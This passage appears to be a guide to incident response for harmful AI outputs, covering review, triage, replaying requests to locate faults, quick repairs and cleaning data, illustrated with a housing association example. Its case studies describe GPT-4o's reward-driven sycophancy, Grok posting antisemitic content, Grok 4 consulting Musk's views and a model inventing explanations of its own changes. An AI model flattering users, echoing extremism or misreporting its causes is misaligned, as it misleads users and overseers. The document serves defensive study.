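Small reviewer errors can distort these estimates. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless reply in 2,500 as harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about four false findings, as many as were found in total in the example. A second person should therefore read every reply the first labels harmful. The second reader should also check some of the replies labeled harmless, because if reviewers miss half the harmful replies, the true number is twice the estimate.

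A simple agreement rate can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 replies and each labels 20 as harmful, but only 10 of these are the same replies. The reviewers still agree on 98% of all replies, because they both pass 970 of them. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If each reviewer had picked 20 replies at random, they would have agreed on 96.08% of the replies on average, so

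κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means that reviewers agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance. Two members of Piao and colleagues' team reached 0.82 when they classified passages from company policies, which is probably easier than judging harm. A low kappa may mean that reviewers are careless or that the rules are unclear. A third person can settle each disputed case and add it to the written rules as an example.

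Reading logs also intrudes on users' privacy. In the example, reviewers read 9,996 harmless replies to find four harmful ones, and many of the harmless ones may discuss debts or illnesses. Masking names reduces the intrusion, but the reviewer may be unable to tell whether "NAME-1 owes £900" went to Amina herself or to her neighbour. The association can instead replace names with labels such as "this user" and "another tenant", which let the reviewer tell the two cases apart.

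Flags can also arrive faster than people can review them. The second check described earlier left 1,854 flags a day, or about 31 hours of reading at a minute each. Four reviewers who each read for seven hours a day can clear 1,680, so the backlog grows by 174 flags a day and reaches 5,220 after 30 days. If reviewers always start with the oldest flags, a serious leak flagged at that point waits about three days for review.

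Reviewing the most serious flags first solves this problem, but reviewers may then never reach the rest, so they should also read a small random sample of the low-priority flags. Many false alarms can also make people stop taking alerts seriously. O'Brien and colleagues recommend several levels of alert, from gentle ones that staff can easily dismiss to emergencies.

### Triage

Triage means deciding how urgent a case is and who should deal with it. Staff first save the evidence, because the service may delete its logs or the developer may replace the model. They need the reply, the model version, the settings, the filter's result and the complete input, including the system prompt, retrieved documents and saved memories. This record contains the same private information that leaked, so the association should store it separately, limit access to the people working on the case, and set a date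 for deleting it. Staff need legal advice before copying some material. Longpre and colleagues warn that even possessing evidence of child sexual abuse material may be illegal, and their form directs such reports to the authorities.

Staff then try to reproduce the reply with the same input and model version. Replies to the same input can vary, so failing to reproduce a fault is not a reason to close the case. A harmful reply in the log is enough to establish that the fault occurred. Repeated attempts to reproduce it mainly show how often it is likely to recur.

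Reviewers then rate the case's severity (how badly the reply could harm someone), reach (how many people it affects or could affect) and reversibility (how far the organisation can undo the harm). Averaging the ratings can hide an emergency. A reply that gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner reaches only one reader, but it needs action within minutes. A recruitment assistant that slightly favours one group may do no obvious harm in any single case, yet affect thousands of applicants.

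Every case needs one named owner, even if several teams work on it, and a deadline for the next decision. The association might allow an hour to stop a continuing leak and two working days to assess a single stereotyped reply. If the owner misses the deadline, the case should go to their manager automatically. The owner can use a table like this one to decide where to send the case.

| What triage finds | Next step | Example |
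|---|---|---|
| The harm could recur and nobody knows the cause | Containment, then a search for the cause | The assistant keeps disclosing neighbours' arrears |
| Private or false text is in a document store, a log or training data | Data cleaning | A public repairs guide contains a tenant's diagnosis |
| The fault persists without retrieval, memory or the association's system prompt | Model correction, usually by the developer | Replies are curter to tenants with foreign names |
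| The reply exposed someone's data, affected a decision about them or may be illegal | Legal review, alongside the other steps | The assistant rejected Fatima's application because of her nationality |
| The reply was appropriate in context, or the report repeats an open case | Closure, with a written reason | Amina received her own balance |

A case can need several of these steps at once. If the assistant discloses Amina's arrears, the association may have to switch off retrieval, correct the labels on her file and ask a lawyer whether to notify her. The association should also count closed cases, because ten separate reports of curt replies may reveal a pattern that a single report would not.

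### Who may act, and how quickly

Much of this procedure comes from computer security. O'Brien and colleagues adapted it for AI in 2023, although they were mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone design a biological weapon. They covered only models whose developers control access to them. Their framework has four stages:

- **Preparation:** the developer identifies possible threats, decides what will trigger a response and assigns responsibilities.
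- **Monitoring and analysis:** staff investigate alerts and separate real incidents from false alarms.
- **Execution:** the developer contains the incident and then repairs its cause.
- **Recovery and follow-up:** the developer tests the repair, restores the service and reviews what went wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving one team overall responsibility and setting a clear escalation route. For example, an analyst might alert the team's director, who alerts the company's head of information security. But some decisions cannot wait for senior staff. O'Brien and colleagues describe Toyota's Andon cord, which any production line worker can pull to trigger a pause. The housing association could similarly let any staff member on duty switch off retrieval, but require a manager's approval to switch it back on.

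This authority works best for actions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. Shutting down the whole service can harm people who depend on it, so O'Brien and colleagues advise agreeing on a fallback in advance, such as an earlier model, simpler software or human staff.

Anthropic's Safeguards team can take harmful outputs to the teams that fine-tune the company's models, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). They may respond by changing a reward model used in training or the system prompt of a deployed model. Anthropic does not say how often this happens or how long it takes.

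OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that followed much the same sequence as the 2023 framework. During internal use of a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI observed failures that its earlier tests had missed, and it paused access. It restored limited access after developing new tests, improving the model and adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Because the case involved unwanted actions during internal use, it does not show how quickly OpenAI responds when a customer reports a reply that is biased or reveals private information.

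### Handing a case to the developer

If triage points to a fault in the model's weights, a deployer that cannot change them has to hand the case to the developer, who may not have known about the fault until then. Rao and colleagues cite research by Bommasani and colleagues, who found that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and tells them.

The report should let the developer repeat the test without asking for more information. It should contain:

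- the model's name, exact version and settings, including whether it reasoned before answering;
- how the deployer accessed it, such as directly or through a cloud company or another product, and in which country;
- the full input and output, with the date and time;
- the number of attempts and how many of them produced the fault;
- for suspected discrimination, the paired requests, the size of the gap and its margin of error;
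- the results with retrieval, memory and the deployer's system prompt switched off;
- who has suffered harm, who else could, and whether the fault is already public;
- what the deployer has done to contain it, and the name of the case's owner.

Longpre and colleagues found that recipients consider public disclosure critical for setting priorities, but only two of the 12 systems included a question about it. A fault that is already public may need faster action because other people can exploit it.

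The evidence often contains private information. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Pratt and Tanjaya that personal data laws and promises to customers can each prevent an organisation from sharing its logs. The association can replace Amina's details with invented ones and check that the fault still occurs, which works for curt replies to tenants with foreign names. But if the model has memorised a real person's phone number, the number is itself the evidence and can't be replaced, so the association needs legal advice and a secure way to send it.

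The deployer should also ask the developer for a case number, a named contact and a decision date, and preferably have these terms in its contract. Among the policies Piao and colleagues studied, 65% of those that mentioned AI committed to a response time, compared with 31% of the others. Across all policies, the commitments ranged from a fixed limit, such as 90 days, to a promise to reply as soon as possible.

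A fault could continue for months before the developer repairs it, so the deployer has to keep its containment measures in place until it has tested the repair. If the developer refuses to act because it considers the behaviour normal, the deployer can submit stronger evidence, such as a larger paired test. If the developer still refuses, the deployer has to rely on the layers it controls or stop using the assistant for that task.

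## Finding the cause and making the first repair

The owner of a confirmed case has to find out which layer of the service produced the harmful reply, and often has to limit the damage before knowing the answer. The reply alone is rarely enough to identify the layer. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, August 2026) reported overtly racist responses in Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that a model writes from search results. Such a response could come from a web page, the model's weights or both.

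### Replaying the request

To find which layer causes the fault, staff resend the logged request many times, change one layer, resend the request the same number of times, and compare how often the fault occurs. When the change is to remove a layer, engineers call the test an ablation. Staff should work in a copy of the service that has the same model version, settings and documents but cannot send emails or change records. Otherwise, each replay of a repair request might book a plumber.

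Suppose a tenant named Fatima tells the housing association's assistant that her boiler has broken, and it asks for proof of her immigration status before it will report the problem. Staff replay her request 200 times, and the assistant asks for proof in 46 replies. When they change her name to Emily, it asks in only 2 of 200. They then restore the name and change one layer at a time, restoring each before changing the next. Finally, they change two layers together.

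| Version of Fatima's request | Replies with the demand, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As logged | 46 | 23% |
| Saved memories removed | 44 | 22% |
| Lettings guide replaced with a repairs leaflet | 6 | 3% |
| One line removed from the system prompt | 16 | 8% |
| Previous model version | 42 | 21% |
| Guide replaced and line removed | 2 | 1% |

With 200 replays, a measured rate of 23% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the small differences for memory and the model version could be due to chance. The other reductions are too large for that. The lettings guide, which retrieval fetched because it mentions boilers, tells staff to check the immigration documents of new applicants from abroad. The line in the system prompt tells the assistant to confirm that people are eligible before offering a service.

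The demand mostly occurs when the guide and the line are both present, and changing either prevents most of it. Replacing the guide lowers the rate by 20 points, and removing the line lowers it by 15. If these were separate causes, the reductions would add up to 35 points, but only 23 points could be removed. Neither text mentions Fatima, who has been a tenant for years, so the link between her name and immigration probably comes from the model's weights. The association can test whether another developer's model makes the same link.

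Staff replace the guide instead of deleting it because a model with no documents may answer so briefly that the fault disappears for an unrelated reason. Changing one layer at a time can also miss a cause, because if two documents each produce the demand on their own, removing either one won't stop it. In that case, staff have to start from the bare model and add the layers back one by one. If the fault occurs with the bare model, its cause is in the weights.

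Real diagnoses are often less tidy. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company investigated complaints in spring 2026 that its coding assistant had got worse. The complaints concerned quality rather than harm, but the method is the same. Anthropic found three causes, which had started on different dates and affected different users:

- On 4 March, it had reduced the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
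- On 26 March, it had released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it had added length limits to the system prompt. It removed them on 20 April.

Together, these problems looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic could not reproduce them at first. Two unrelated changes had hidden the reasoning bug during internal testing, and the company needed more than a week to confirm its cause. It has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers use. The length limits had passed weeks of testing. Anthropic discovered their effect only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

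### Five quick repairs

The usual first repairs differ in how fast they work, which conversations they reach and what else they change.

| Repair | Typical speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filter rule | Minutes to hours | Replies that pass through that filter | Blocks harmless replies with similar wording |
| System prompt change | Minutes to hours | Conversations that use that prompt | May fail in some replies and alter unrelated ones |
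| Removal of a document | Minutes, once staff have found every copy | Replies that would have used the document | Users lose its useful content too |
| Switching off a feature | Minutes | Everyone who reaches the feature by that route | Users lose the whole feature |
| Rollback | Hours to a day | Everyone on the new version | Brings back the older version's faults |

In Fatima's case, a filter rule against any mention of immigration documents could stop the demand within the hour. But Fatima would see a notice instead of getting her boiler repaired, and an applicant who asked which documents to bring would get no answer. Removing the lettings guide from the search for repair requests would do less damage, and the faulty text can be deleted at its source later. Returning to the previous model would barely help, because that version produces the demand nearly as often.

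A new instruction in the system prompt is easy to write, but models do not always follow it, as the tests of confidentiality rules showed. An instruction can also affect other tasks, as Anthropic's length limits did. Because prompts are easy to change, changes need a second person's approval. In February 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its chatbot Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI reversed the change after users found the instruction in Grok's publicly visible prompt.

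Switching off a feature in one place doesn't stop people from using it elsewhere. In January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, after people had used it to make undressed images of women and children. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still let people generate images without a subscription.

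### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI's account covers the whole course of the repair, although sycophancy is a different fault from bias or a privacy leak.

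OpenAI staff monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, they began a rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Some users may therefore have had the faulty version for about five days, with the prompt change in place only towards the end. OpenAI gives no figure for how much the prompt change helped.

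The fault came from a training update that combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that guide reinforcement learning. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing the changes separately did not reveal the problem because each looked beneficial on its own. Saved memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that they do so in general. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback.

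OpenAI's checks before release had also missed the fault. Its standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because users had responded well. It had therefore used user approval both as a training target and as evidence that the update was ready. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to the process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when other measures look good.

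### Grok's obsolete instructions in July 2025

Grok replies publicly to X users who mention its account. In July 2025, it praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code around the model added obsolete instructions to Grok's input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The instructions remained active for 16 hours, according to xAI.

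Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but the public account continued to answer users until the afternoon. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the account first stopped posting text and produced only images, then stopped producing images too. xAI also began deleting posts. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the company said it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts. The shutdown, the deletions and the announcement of the new filter all came days before xAI published a cause.

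xAI used ablations to find the instructions responsible and named three. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to echo the extremism in a thread instead of refusing to join in. It removed the obsolete code, restructured the system and said it was publishing the new prompt. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports that xAI switched the account back on when it issued its explanation on Saturday, more than three days after the shutdown.

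Some evidence supports xAI's claim that the fault lay outside the underlying model. Users could still talk to Grok in a private tab, and the blogger thezvi noted in *No, Grok, No* that all reports of misbehavior concerned the public version. The comparison resembles an ablation, but nobody outside xAI could be sure that both versions used the same weights.

But thezvi, writing before xAI's explanation, doubted that the prompt alone could cause such behaviour and suspected that further training had contributed. Early on, NPR and others suspected a different instruction, which allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. thezvi was confident that this line would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. xAI does not seem to have blamed it, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found a similar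 instruction in the revised prompt. xAI named the three lines it blamed but did not give the failure rate with and without each, so outsiders cannot judge how much the weights contributed.

Some users asked Grok itself about the cause. According to one, it replied that Musk had adjusted it to point out patterns in Jewish surnames. Such answers are poor evidence because a model may be able to read its current instructions, but it has no record of who changed its code or training, so it may invent an explanation.

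### Faults in the weights and in the surrounding code

The obsolete instructions were part of Grok's input, so deleting them could remove that cause completely. GPT-4o's sycophancy was in its weights, so a prompt change could only suppress it. OpenAI could remove the sycophancy quickly because the company still had an earlier version of the model without the update. A rollback is not a quick fix if a fault has built up over several versions.

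A harmless fault of this kind appears in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and later models used it even more. Logs pointed to "Nerdy", an optional personality with its own system prompt. It produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per reply, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

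(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

During training, mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in replies without the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt alone does not seem to explain the figures. OpenAI found that a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit then spread beyond that style, probably in part because OpenAI used the model's own replies as examples for further fine-tuning. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions fell in GPT-5.4. However, GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. A demeaning stereotype could spread the same way, and removing the prompt that first revealed it would leave it in the model's weights.

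Faults in code are usually easier to remove, but the repair can still take a long time to reach everyone. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office workers, summarised emails in users' drafts and sent items even when they were marked confidential and company rules excluded them. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the problem dated from at least 21 January. Microsoft logged it on 3 February, identified a code error and began deploying a patch within three hours. The patch was still being rolled out to some customers on 19 February, more than two weeks later.

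ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes a Microsoft statement that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, because the users had written the emails themselves. The harm was therefore smaller than if Copilot had shown the emails to colleagues, but the safeguard that companies relied on had still failed. Microsoft's first alert described the fault only as "improperly summarizing email messages", and The Stack reports that it went largely unnoticed for two weeks. Customers who did not know that confidential emails were involved had little reason to restrict the assistant while they waited for a fix. xAI, by contrast, shut down Grok's public replies before explaining the cause.

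In October 2026, Meta suspended a feature that let users share their chats with Muse, its AI agent. Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, reports that researchers had accessed 6,800 shared conversations, some containing internal company documents. Each conversation's web address contained a descriptive title and a random identifier. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that both could appear in searchable records of the domain name system. Replaying requests to the model would not have revealed the fault, which was in how the service shared conversations.

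### When a temporary repair becomes permanent

A quick repair becomes permanent when the service depends on it and nobody is still working on the cause. It is hidden if the people who later change the service do not know about it.

A temporary repair can end up in a finished product, as happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI began training the model before it found the source of the goblins, so staff added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them. Gizmodo reports that users later spotted the instruction in the published code. OpenAI has since explained the instruction and provided a command that removes it, so anyone can compare the model's behaviour with and without it. A deployer using a model through a service that keeps such instructions secret may be unable to tell whether the developer has repaired a fault or only suppressed it.

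xAI labelled one of its temporary repairs. Grok 4, released in the same week as the "MechaHitler" posts, often looked up Musk's opinions before it answered questions on disputed subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a note in the system prompt that called this undesirable and promised a fix to the underlying model. Such a note tells later staff why an instruction exists. It would be more useful with an owner and a date for the promised fix.

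An instruction that keeps acquiring exceptions is a warning sign. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme from the earlier incident. xAI instructed the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracked these changes, records that xAI later added the words "even when asked" (Willison, 2025), possibly because it had found that the first version did not cover enough cases.

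Filter counts can also show that a repair has only hidden the fault. If a rule blocked 40 replies a day in June and blocks 60 in September, the cause is probably still active, even though users no longer see the harmful text. Another sign is that the fault returns wherever the repair is missing, such as in a new app that uses the same model with a different prompt.

Suppose the association had left the lettings guide and the eligibility line in place, and only told the assistant never to ask existing tenants about their immigration status. The share of replies demanding it might fall from 23% to 1%. Six months later, a new employee shortens the prompt and deletes the instruction because it seems unnecessary, and the demand returns. To prevent this, the association can record who owns each temporary repair, which fault it suppresses and when it expires. Before that date, staff replay Fatima's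 request in the copy of the service without the instruction. If the rate is still close to 23%, the cause remains and someone has to work on it. If the rate stays near 1%, for example because the association has changed models, they can consider removing the instruction after a larger test. Removing it is worthwhile because an instruction written for one model can make another model worse. Anthropic now tells its staff to apply model-specific changes only to the models they were written for.

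## Cleaning training data, document stores and logs

Data cleaning means finding faulty text and deleting, masking or correcting it. The first repairs after a harmful output usually leave that text in place. For example, if a page in a housing association's public repairs guide mentions a tenant's diagnosis, staff can block the guide from the assistant's search, but the page still exists, and copies may too. Cleaning a document store can take effect within minutes, but cleaning training data affects users only once they get a new model.

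### What cleaning means in each place

| Place | What staff clean | When the change reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Duplicates, private details and unwanted subjects | When the developer trains and releases a new model |
| Fine-tuning examples | Faulty or revealing model answers | When someone repeats the fine-tuning from an earlier version and releases the result |
| Preference ratings | Ratings that reward harmful replies | After a new reward model, new reinforcement learning and a release |
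| Retrieval index | Documents and everything the service derived from them | After the next update of the index |
| Cache of stored replies | Replies based on the faulty text | As soon as staff delete them, or when they expire |
| Logs kept for training | Private or harmful exchanges | When a model trained on the cleaned logs replaces the current one |

Cleaning training data does not change an existing model, because the model does not use that data after training. A developer cannot simply subtract a passage's effect from the weights, because that effect depends on what the model learned before and after it. The developer has to retrain the model or train it further, for example through unlearning. Cleaning can even come too late for a model that is still in training, as happened with GPT-5.5's references to goblins.

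Logs need cleaning because they contain the harmful replies. If the association fine-tunes a new assistant on old conversations, the new assistant may learn to write curtly to tenants with foreign names.

### Repairing a retrieval index

A retrieval system splits each file into chunks, turns every chunk into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and stores the embeddings in a searchable index. Deleting the original file may leave the chunks and their indexed embeddings in place.

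AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* tells customers to synchronise the index each time they remove a file. The change may take a few more minutes to appear. Until September 2026, customers of AWS's managed version had to start each synchronisation manually or write software to do it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling* (2026), they can now choose a daily, weekly or monthly schedule. On a monthly schedule, the assistant could keep retrieving a deleted page for weeks. In urgent cases, staff can start a synchronisation by hand. For some types of storage, they can also delete the document directly from the index, as AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base* explains.

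Some systems do not detect deleted files unless staff set them up to do so. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* explains that its indexing tool picks up changed files automatically but needs a special policy to detect deletions. Customers have to set this policy before the tool first runs. Otherwise, files deleted before the policy was set stay in the index, and Microsoft suggests building a new index. The policy also does not work when one file produces several index entries, so staff have to delete those entries separately. In *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data*, one customer, lakshmi (2024), reported still getting answers from a deleted document after resetting and rerunning the tool.

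Once a deletion reaches the index, the record generally stops appearing in search results. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) deleted records from five search systems in 270 trials, and none reappeared in the top 40 results. However, the embeddings of deleted records can remain in storage files and backups. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) partly rebuilt deleted text from such files, including some people's names. This requires access to the files, which ordinary users do not have. In the paper's tests, encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion prevented the text from being rebuilt.

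Other documents may contain the same information. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested a model that looks up facts in a database instead of storing them in its weights. They deleted each fact under all its listed names and then asked about it, 12,228 times in all. The model still answered correctly in 0.7% to 13.6% of cases, depending on the database. With retrieval switched off, it answered correctly in only 0.11%, so nearly all the correct answers depended on similar entries that remained. The highest rate came from a database with planted paraphrases, such as an entry on the "seat of government" that remained after the entry on the capital was deleted. Similarly, the association might delete a letter about Amina's arrears but overlook minutes that discuss "the tenant at number 12".

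A cache can also keep returning an old answer after a repair. *Local-Splitter* (2026) describes a cache that compares each new question with earlier ones and, if it finds a close enough match, returns the stored reply without calling the model. An expiry time limits how long a faulty reply stays in use. *FinCacheServe* (2026) describes a safer design that links each stored reply to the versions of the documents it was based on, so the service stops using the reply when one of them changes. Without such a link, staff should empty the cache after every repair.

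### Tracing a reply to its training text

A deployer usually lacks access to the training data and has to ask the developer to search it. The simplest method is an exact text search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) provides one for the open OLMo models, whose training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool's index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there, as in a dictionary. A search can start in the middle of the list and discard half of what remains at each step, so about 42 steps are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. Starting at each token of a reply, the tool finds the longest passage that also appears in the data. It then scores each passage by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens and keeps those with the lowest scores, which favors long passages with rare words. It displays up to ten source documents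 for each passage it keeps. The search took about 4.5 seconds for an average reply.

A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues caution that it does not prove the document caused the reply. A search without a match is even less conclusive. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break can make a search miss a copy, so an exact count is only a minimum. A broken search can also return nothing, so staff should first search for a passage they know is in the data.

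Near-duplicate search allows for small changes. A common measure of similarity divides the number of word sequences that two texts share by the number of distinct sequences in both. Changing one word in the 13-word sentence about the arrears panel left four of its nine five-word sequences intact, which gives

similarity = 4 / (9 + 9 − 4) ≈ 0.29

Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word document gives a similarity of 491 / 501, or about 0.98, so the method finds lightly edited pages. But it can easily miss a private sentence that reappears in different words or on an otherwise different page. It can also match unrelated texts. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports false matches among long documents in a large multilingual dataset, whose builders searched those documents for shared passages instead.

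Text searches are little help in finding the source of a habit, such as curtness towards people with foreign names, because the wording can differ every time. Influence estimates are meant for such cases. They estimate how a reply would change if the developer retrained the model without a particular passage:

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is the training passage, *q* is the reply, and *L* is the loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly. The gradient ∇*L* shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If the gradients for *z* and *q* point in similar directions, training on the passage also makes the reply more likely. The matrix *H* describes how the gradients change as the weights change. It is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

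In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three of these approximations. They trained small models with and without the sentences that linked two names, such as Paris and France, and selected the facts that a model learned only when those sentences were included. For each fact, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. At best, 35% of these contained both names. For the model trained on Wikipedia, one method mostly picked sentences that mentioned only one of the two names. The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, with up to 86% correct. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead developers to remove the wrong data.

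Influence estimates become less accurate when a fact is repeated across training documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. An ordinary word search did well throughout because the facts contained distinctive terms. The influence methods improved greatly when they scored only the most relevant tokens of each document and gave more weight to words the model had predicted confidently.

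A developer looking for a name or account number should therefore start with a word search. Influence estimates can suggest sources for a biased habit, but the developer has to test them, for example by retraining a small model without the suspected passages. The estimates also depend on the method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim about where a reply came from.

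### From the first copy to the retest

For the repairs guide, staff start by searching for the tenant's name, address and diagnosis, including in other spellings and languages. They also read documents with a similar meaning, because a paraphrase may contain none of these words. For each copy they find, they can delete the page if it has no other use, mask the diagnosis if the page also explains how to report a leak, or correct a false statement. If the fault is in preference ratings, for example because a rater tended to prefer curt replies when the recipient had a foreign name, other people can re-rate those replies.

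Staff should record what they changed, where and why, without copying the private text into the record. They can instead store a keyed hash of the passage, which lets software recognise an exact copy if a later import brings it back. They then rebuild whatever depended on the old text, such as the index, the cache or a fine-tuned model. Finally, they test the repair with the original request and with rewordings of it.

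### Why deleting one copy may achieve little

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that models trained on web text memorised about a tenth as much when repeated text was removed first. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only once, and that reproduction rose faster than the number of copies. Removing 99 of 100 copies should therefore help a great deal, but removing only one would achieve almost nothing.

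Deduplication also misses some copies. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) re-examined the models from the 2021 study and found that deduplication had reduced memorization of passages repeated up to about 100 times, but not of more frequent ones. Overlooked near-duplicates are a likely reason. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten copies of test passages in training data and measured how well the model's behaviour revealed which passages it had seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.90 for identical copies and still 0.87 when each copy had four tokens replaced. Changes of this kind can hide copies from deduplication software.

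Memorisation also depends on the size of the training set. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and other texts up to 256 times into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion weights. The models memorised a text less well when they trained on 500 billion tokens than when they trained on 100 billion with the same number of copies. They could also forget texts that appeared only early in training. However, developers often use larger training sets for larger models, and *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models repeated more personal information when they were larger or trained for longer.

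Counting copies of a personal detail is less useful for fine-tuning data. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found no consistent link between how many copies of a detail there were and how easily it could be recovered. A deployer that fine-tunes a model on tenants' letters should therefore check every letter, even if each appears only once.

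A model may also work out a deleted fact from other text. In the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the share of facts the model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% when they removed the sentences that linked the two names in a fact, along with many that mentioned only one of them. Inference may not explain all of the remaining correct answers, because the search may have missed some sentences and the model could choose from a list of possible answers. A model can plausibly infer a country's capital from other text, but not a random account number.

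### Filtering data before training

Developers now clean much of their data before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates and near-duplicates, filtering out sexual content, and scrubbing sensitive personal information from all pretraining data. It does not report how much of each the filters missed.

Filtering can remove knowledge of an entire subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with information related to biological weapons by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents flagged by the list in the final stage of training, and took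 less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no measurable loss of other abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens. But they could still use the information when it appeared in their input, as Apertus did with the records in its system prompt. A word list is likely to find prejudice and private facts less reliably than material on biological weapons, which has a specialised vocabulary, because they often appear in ordinary words.

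### When removing some data exposes other people's

Removing one person's details can make a retrained model reveal someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses, each only once, into encyclopedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and collected every inserted address it produced.

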